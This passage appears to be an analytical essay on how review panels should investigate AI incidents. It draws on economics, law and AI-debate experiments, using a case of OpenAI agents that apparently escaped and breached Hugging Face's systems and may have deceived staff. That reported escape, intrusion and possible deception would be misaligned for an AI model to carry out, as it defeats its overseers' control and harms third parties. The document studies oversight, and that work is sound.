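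Near misses are especially useful to a review panel because they include cases where an alert was raised but no harm followed, which an ordinary incident record leaves out. Safe harbour for developers who report incidents is harder to judge, because it may bring in more reports, but a developer might also report quickly to gain protection for conduct that deserved a penalty. A trial is a sensible way to find out which effect is larger.

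The transcripts METR worked from gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR had to estimate the times, and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. A preservation rule could therefore require companies to record exact times from the start and to store copies of the logs where agents can't reach them. It should also cover staff messages, which are more direct evidence of what the company knew than anything the agents wrote.

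Evidence can be preserved but inaccessible to investigators. After the breach, OpenAI closed the main model even to its own researchers, which was reasonable because the model had just helped to attack another company. But under METR's proposal for investigating such incidents, as The Decoder describes it, outsiders would be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also search the training data for similar incidents, and ideally have the developer remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed. Letting approved investigators run a secure copy under supervision would keep the model contained while allowing them to test it.

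METR accepts that an investigation on this scale could take weeks or months and a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A panel can likewise publish wide ranges early and narrow them as evidence arrives, dating each version so that readers can see what changed.

### When a panel should decline

A panel can safely answer a question when every plausible version of the missing evidence would support the same answer. Nothing in OpenAI's training records is likely to change the finding that its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The panel has less basis for judging whether training produced the behaviour, because METR's inquiry did not cover that question. A panel that put the probability at 70% would mostly be reporting its members' earlier opinions about how AI models learn.

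A panel that cannot see the training data can still give conditional answers. Members could estimate how likely it is that training was responsible if the data contain hundreds of similar incidents, and how likely if they contain none. These estimates draw on expertise the members have, and the panel can use them if the data become available.

If the missing records are due in two weeks and nobody has to act before then, the panel should wait. If a regulator has to decide tomorrow, a range of 49% to 80% is more useful to her than a refusal, because she may take the same action anywhere within that range. The panel should decline to give a judgement when the range is wide enough to support opposite decisions and nobody can defend a narrower range.

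The organiser should decide in advance when the panel may decline a question, because a panel that skips hard questions will look more accurate than it is. Suppose five of its ten questions have an expected Brier penalty of 0.05 each and the other five 0.25 each. Answering all ten gives an expected score of 0.15, and declining the hard five lowers it to 0.05, although the panel's judgement is no better. The panel should publish the number of questions it declined beside its score. For each declined question, it should name the missing evidence and who holds it, and state that declining is not a finding in anyone's favour.

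## What interested parties do to the result

Missing evidence is harder to judge when someone had a reason to leave it out. Anyone with a stake in a panel's answer can withhold records, argue a case, nominate members or persuade a member to report a false estimate, and most of these don't require lying. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose the dates that METR examined. A journalist reported ties between the UN panel and donors who had financed AI companies.

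### When silence counts as evidence

Suppose a developer has a log of how its staff responded to an alert, which it can withhold but can't forge. A panel that saw the log would grade the response from 1 (careless) to 5 (careful). Before seeing it, the panel thinks all five grades are equally likely. If the panel assumes the average grade of 3 whenever it gets no log, a developer whose log deserves a 1 gains two grades by withholding it.

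A more sceptical panel can work out what silence means:

1. Developers with a 4 or 5 will publish, because they beat the average. Silence therefore suggests a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2.
2. A developer with a 3 now does better by publishing, so silence suggests a 1 or 2, which average 1.5.
3. A developer with a 2 publishes as well, which leaves only the 1s, and the panel can treat silence as a 1.

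Economists call this *unravelling*, and it means a panel may need only one party's evidence, even if that party is biased. For this to work, according to *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), the decision-maker must think strategically and be well informed about both the relevant facts and what the party wants.

The reasoning breaks down if the panel doesn't know whether there is a log. Suppose half of all developers have none, for innocent reasons, and their staff's conduct would average a 3. Each grade of log then accounts for 10% of developers. If those with a 1 or 2 keep quiet, the average grade among silent developers is

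(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2)/(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.6

A developer with a 3 still publishes, but one with a 2 no longer has a reason to. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities that no log exists.

| Chance that no log exists | Logs that developers withhold | Grade for silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Grade 1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | Grade 1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | Grades 1 and 2 | 2.6 |
| 90% | Grades 1 and 2 | 2.9 |

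The panel's doubt about whether a developer still has its log helps careless developers and hurts careful ones. If the panel thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer has the log, one that withholds a damning log gets a 2.6 instead of a 1. An excellent developer that lost its log in a server reset also gets a 2.6. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model, where full truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium once the listener is unsure what the speaker knows.

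A rule that makes developers preserve logs therefore helps even a panel that never sees them. If the rule cuts the chance that logs are missing for an innocent reason from 50% to 10%, the grade a panel gives a silent developer falls from 2.6 to 1.7, and developers whose records would earn a 2 start publishing them. A panel can get some of the same benefit by asking for an index of records before it asks for their contents. The index would list each log and message archive, the dates it covers and who holds it. A named officer of the company would confirm that the index is complete.

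It is also hard for the panel to know what the party wants. Unravelling depends on this because the panel has to rank the logs by how much the developer would want to show them. If AI companies profit from stories about startling machines, as Tucker and colleagues suspect, a developer may want to look careful to a court and powerful to investors, and the panel can't tell which kind of log it would hide. Developers also withhold material to protect security or keep it from competitors, so what they withhold may not be embarrassing.

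People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants decided whether to disclose private information and others guessed what it was. The first group disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. An incident panel rarely gets such feedback, because it judges one case and may never learn what the developer held back. An organiser could supply some by having members practise on closed cases in which the withheld documents later came out.

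### Letting both sides argue

An organiser who doubts that the panel is sceptical enough can invite the developer's opponents to present evidence too. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties is not generally enough to inform a naive or ill-informed decision-maker. But if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or remove the need for scepticism and prior knowledge, because each side wants to reveal what the other would hide.

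*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a civil trial in which the jury starts with a bias and treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side has picked what to show. In the model, the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

A simplified example shows how a panel's naivety about selected evidence can do little harm. Suppose 70% of the entries in a log support the claim that staff ignored a warning, and 30% count against it. The critics and the developer each search 100 entries and present only those that help them, so the critics present 70 and the developer presents 30. A panel that treats the 100 presented entries as a random sample correctly concludes that 70% of the log supports the claim, because the two sides' selections cancel out.

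They cancel only because both sides could search equally hard. The table varies only the number of entries each side can search.

| Entries the critics search | Entries the developer searches | Share of the evidence shown that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 70% |
| 100 | 400 | 37% |
| 20 | 100 | 32% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% |

The last two rows are closer to an AI incident, since the developer usually owns the logs. Tucker and colleagues used published documents to argue against the UN panel's reading, while OpenAI could search everything it had kept. In a debate between them, OpenAI's access to more evidence would give it an advantage even if the chair divided the speaking time fairly.

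An organiser can correct much of this bias by making each side state how many entries it searched. In the second row, the critics searched 100 entries and found 70 that helped their case, while the developer searched 400 and found 120 that helped its own. Both results imply that 70% of entries support the claim, so the panel can work out the true share even though each side presented only the entries that helped it. This works only if the search counts are honest, which an organiser can check more easily than motives, and if the critics can search at least some of the logs themselves.

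### Why hire partisans

The case for advocates so far assumes that the evidence has already been found. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) addresses the earlier problem of getting someone to look for it. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains the argument, a decision is easier to verify than an investigator's findings, so the investigator's reward has to depend on the decision. But a single investigator then has little reason to look for evidence on both sides, because conflicting findings cancel out and leave the decision unchanged.

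Suppose a search for incriminating evidence and a search for excusing evidence each have a 30% chance of success and cost one unit of effort. The panel changes its view only if it receives evidence on one side and not the other. A neutral investigator gets a bonus when the panel's view changes. One search earns the bonus 30% of the time, and both searches earn it 42% of the time:

2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42

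The second search raises the neutral investigator's chance of a bonus by only 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 1/0.12, or 8.3 units, to make that search worthwhile. An advocate who gets a bonus only when the panel moves her way wins it 21% of the time, so a bonus of 1/0.21, or 4.8 units, is enough to make her search. On average, the organiser pays the neutral investigator 3.5 units and the two advocates 2.0 units in total. The neutral investigator is even less useful if she finds something on the first side she searches, because a discovery on the other side could only lose her the bonus.

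Few people who review AI incidents get a bonus that depends on the verdict, and METR took no payment. But reputation may create a similar incentive if reports of fault attract more attention than reports of mixed evidence. An organiser can reduce this pressure by paying for a stated amount of searching and asking for a record of it, whatever the reviewers find.

Beniers and colleagues add that if one advocate finds strong evidence early, the other may give up unless the organiser also pays her for keeping the decision where it started. Having the advocates search one after the other costs less, but it either delays the decision or leaves each side less time to search. Their model assumes that advocates can't conceal or forge what they find. Advocacy therefore remedies a lack of effort, but a panel still needs another way to deal with a developer that withholds a damaging message it has found.

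### When a panel should investigate for itself

Alternatively, the panel can gather the evidence itself, as judges do in much of continental Europe. Lawyers call this an inquisitorial procedure. In an adversarial procedure, the parties decide what to present. Theory does not settle which is better. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin) finds that hearing the parties works better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) finds that neither procedure is always better, because the parties know more but an ideal investigator is neutral.

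In Kobayashi and Froeb's model, an adversarial panel judges from the most favourable piece of evidence on each side, while an inquisitorial panel takes the average of a sample. Some questions about an incident clearly require the average. A panel would learn very little about what a typical agent did from one shocking transcript and one reassuring transcript, each picked from 1,300. It could still use them to settle whether any agent had ever meant to deceive OpenAI's staff.

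*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010) reports several years of laboratory experiments on both procedures. A participant acting as referee decided between two parties, one of whom deserved to lose and knew a hidden fact that would discredit him. Under the adversarial procedure, the two parties controlled all the evidence and the referee stayed silent until the decision. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the referee ran the inquiry and treated the parties as witnesses.

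The better procedure depended on what the deserving party knew. When only the undeserving party knew anything about the hidden fact, the inquisitorial procedure exposed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the deserving party had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better, presumably because that party knew what to ask about. Block and Parker later examined the rounds in which the fact was never revealed. Inquisitorial referees were more accurate in those rounds too, while adversarial referees were more inclined to split the money equally.

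Both situations arise in the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face has its own server logs, so it has clues to what the agents did there and can challenge a misleading account. It has no such clues to what OpenAI's managers read in June and wouldn't know which message to ask for, so on that question a panel would do better with investigators who can search the messages themselves. One inquiry can use both procedures, choosing between them for each question.

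### Experiments with AI advocates

Researchers have recently tested advocacy by having language models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. They mainly want to know whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but an incident panel faces much the same difficulty when it listens to a developer's engineers. Researchers usually compare these debates with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which is right about half the time.

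In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 Americans and others recruited online to judge 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics.

Participants gave a first answer, questioned the AI models over three rounds and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser.

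Debate also improved calibration, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 for the single adviser (lower is better). Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so people who heard a debate did only slightly better than that, and people who heard one adviser did worse.

The average for the single adviser hides a large difference between good and bad advice. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. When the adviser wrongly contradicted people who had started with the right answer, about half of them changed their minds. One honest adviser was therefore better than a debate. If *h* is the chance that the adviser is arguing for the truth, the two are equally good when

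84*h* + 37(1 − *h*) = 70

which gives *h* = 0.70. On these figures, a panel should prefer a debate unless it is at least 70% sure that its one briefer is on the right side. A developer's own account of whether it was careless is unlikely to meet that standard, although its account of how its servers work probably would.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on obscure scientific topics, in five experiments with 507 people. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The judges were choosing between two answers, so 57.6% is only modestly better than chance. Panels that used a weighted vote did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

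Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. Carro and colleagues noticed that when similar judges deliberated, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. When the judges were diverse, minorities with the wrong answer gave way more often.

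Two other experiments with AI judges suggest when debate is useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, on code and logic problems, debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Removing the rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so the paper recommends replacing debate with a single independent critique, which takes less computation. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two advisers worked through their disagreement together. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

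It might help a lay panel if the two sides' engineers first wrote a joint statement of what they agree and disagree on. Specialist panels may learn more from watching the engineers argue. The experiments tested debate under more favourable conditions than a real dispute would offer. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters, so neither side had more skill, money or evidence than the other.

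### Members who have a side

Each party could nominate some of the panel's members, as parties often do in arbitration, instead of arguing before the panel. Experiments that assign people a side at random suggest that many nominees would fail to be neutral even if they sincerely tried. The random assignment rules out the possibility that people chose the side they already believed in.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues began this line of research in the 1990s by giving students the file of a dispute, making each one the plaintiff or the defendant, and asking what a judge would award. After half an hour of preparation, students tended to overestimate the strength of their own side's case, and pairs who disagreed about the likely award often failed to settle. In their 1995 experiment, 28% of pairs failed to settle when students knew their role before reading the file, compared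 with 6% when they learned it afterwards. The role seems to affect how people read the evidence, not only what they say about it.

In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) tested advocates instead of parties. In groups of three, 391 students in his classes at two leading American law schools argued a real insider-trading case, with one student for the government, one for the defendant and one acting as judge. In most of the classes, students received their roles and materials less than an hour before predicting who would win in the Supreme Court. Of those who had argued for the government, 50% predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of those who had acted as judge.

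At least one side must have been biased, because the students had the same materials and only their roles differed, though Spamann can't say which group was closest to the truth. The gap was about the same for students who had known their role for five days as for those who had known it for under an hour. Spamann also reminded some students that they were now answering as a "neutral, sober observer". Their gap was 26 percentage points, compared with 31 for students who argued under the same conditions without the reminder. The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect, but an organiser shouldn't rely on asking nominees to be impartial.

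Letting each side nominate one member limits how far the nominees shift the panel's average. Suppose a panel of five has three neutral members who say 40%, and two nominees who say 50% and 20%, matching Spamann's groups. Their mean is 38%, two points below the neutral figure. If the side that says 20% nominates both, the mean is 32%. But the nominees can also influence the other three in discussion, and a balanced pair doesn't protect an interested group that has no nominee, such as the customers whose datasets the agents opened.

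More demanding exercises have worked better than reminders. Spamann reports that Babcock and colleagues eliminated the bias by asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Mark Schweizer eliminated it by asking people for each input to a probability calculation, then showing them the answer those inputs implied. Neither experiment used lawyers or legal questions. Earlier, 212 practising lawyers thought of reasons why they might fail and became no less confident, so writing down weaknesses may work less well for professionals with a real client.

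An organiser could also keep nominees from knowing who nominated them. Each party submits several names, the organiser chooses one from each list, and nobody tells the members which list they were on. This fails if a nominee works for the developer or has written publicly about the case. A partial substitute is to have every member read the record and submit a first estimate before learning about any nomination. The safest arrangement is for parties to nominate people who would brief the panel and answer its questions but not vote. The parties could still object to a few proposed members, as lawyers did when they struck names from the list for a summary jury trial.

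### What one false estimate can do

A dishonest member, unlike a merely biased one, can report whatever number moves the panel's answer furthest, even if she doesn't believe it. Suppose that, of the five members who gave 60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 90% to the claim that someone with authority had read a report of the escape, the member at 60% wants to protect OpenAI and reports 1% instead. In the last column, one of the members at 70% also reports 1%.

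| Rule | All five honest | One reports 1% | Two report 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 74% | 62% | 48% |
| Median | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one from each end | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Log-odds average | 76% | 53% | 28% |
| Log-odds average, extremised by 1.5 | 85% | 55% | 19% |

One false report distorts the log-odds average most, because this rule treats an extreme answer as strong evidence. If the first member reports 0.1% instead of 1%, the average falls to 42%, and her report alone changes the panel's answer from "probably" to "probably not". The rules that gained most in forecasting tournaments are therefore the riskiest when a member has a stake in the answer.

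As long as most members are honest, dishonest members can't push the median outside the range of the honest answers, but they can still move it within that range. If the members who answered 80% and 90% had both reported 1%, the median would have fallen to 60%.

The trimmed mean gives similar protection if it discards enough answers. In 2024, the computer scientists Yongkang Guo and Yuqing Kong proved that if at most *k* members of a panel giving yes-or-no reports are dishonest, the best defence against the worst case is to discard the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and average the rest. Their proof assumes that error is measured as absolute error and that dishonest members are not too large a share of the panel. The organiser still has to guess *k*. On a panel of five, guarding against two dishonest members means discarding every report except the median.

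A member may exaggerate even if she has no outside interest and only wants the panel to agree with her. If the member at 60% reports 0%, the mean falls from 74% to 62%, which is as close as she can bring it to her own view. If the member at 90% retaliates by reporting 100%, the mean becomes 64%, and readers can't learn either member's real belief from her report. If the panel reports the median instead, a member who wants its answer close to her own belief can't gain by exaggerating.

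Paying members for accuracy helps only if their outside stake is small. Suppose a member believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*. The organiser reduces her pay by *S* dollars times her Brier penalty, and she would gain *V* dollars if the panel's mean fell from 100% to 0%. On a panel of *n* members, the expected cost of her report, apart from a part she can't change, is

*S*(*p* − *q*)² + *Vp*/*n*

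This is lowest when *p* = *q* − *V*/(2*nS*). With five members and $1,000 for both *S* and *V*, she lowers her report by 10 percentage points. But the stakes in a dispute are usually much larger. If an injured firm claims $10 million and the parties bargain around the panel's estimate, lowering the mean from 74% to 62% is worth about $1.2 million to the developer. The member could do this by reporting 1% instead of 60%, which would reduce her expected pay by about $350. No realistic payment for accuracy could match the developer's gain.

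Robust rules also have a drawback. An outlying answer has little effect on the median, whether the member who gave it is lying or has decisive evidence. Anonymity makes the two cases harder to tell apart because it protects honest dissenters and liars equally. The organiser can keep a private record of names, ask everyone to disclose their interests, and require written evidence for any answer far from the rest. If the evidence holds up, the other members can revise their estimates, and the median will then move.

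The choice of rule should therefore depend on who is on the panel. The log-odds average suits members with no stake in the answer, whose extreme estimates probably reflect what they know. The median is safer when the organiser can't rule out that some members have a stake. For a panel on the Hugging Face breach, an organiser could name the median as the main result in advance and publish the log-odds average beside it. If the two differed widely, readers would know that a few extreme answers had a large effect on the average.

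### Who decides that a forecast came true

An interested party can also influence how a forecast is resolved, without trying to change the forecast itself. A dispute on Polymarket, an online prediction market, illustrates the risk. Polymarket users trade shares that pay out if a stated event occurs. When they dispute the outcome, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it. Each token counts as one vote, and holders who vote with the losing side forfeit a small part of their tokens.

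In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The token holders resolved the question as "yes" in the last week of March, although the two governments had announced no final agreement and did not sign one until 30 April. Users reported that a single holder had used three accounts to cast about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, and accused that holder of manipulating the result. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome contradicted its clarification of the question but refused refunds.

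Token holders could bet on a question and then vote on its answer, so the accusation was plausible. But a large holder with no bet might have voted the same way, because voters are penalised for being in the minority. Once they expect a "yes", it pays to vote "yes" whether or not it is true. Scoring panel members against their peers has the same weakness, but here money was also at stake.

A panel that resolves its own forecasts has a milder version of the problem. For example, the experts whose votes will settle the Forecasting Research Institute's question about artificial general intelligence have published forecasts to defend. Few would knowingly vote against the evidence, but in a borderline case the definition is loose enough that they could sincerely favor the answer that matches their forecasts.

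The organiser can prevent most of this by writing the resolution criteria before anyone forecasts and naming a person or document outside the panel to settle the question. Neither the panel members nor the person who resolves the question should hold bets on it or work for a party to the dispute. The criteria should also include a rule for cancelling the question if the evidence is unclear at the deadline, so that nobody is under pressure to force an answer. For a forecast about California's lawsuit against OpenAI, someone with no stake in the case could resolve the question from the court's published judgment.
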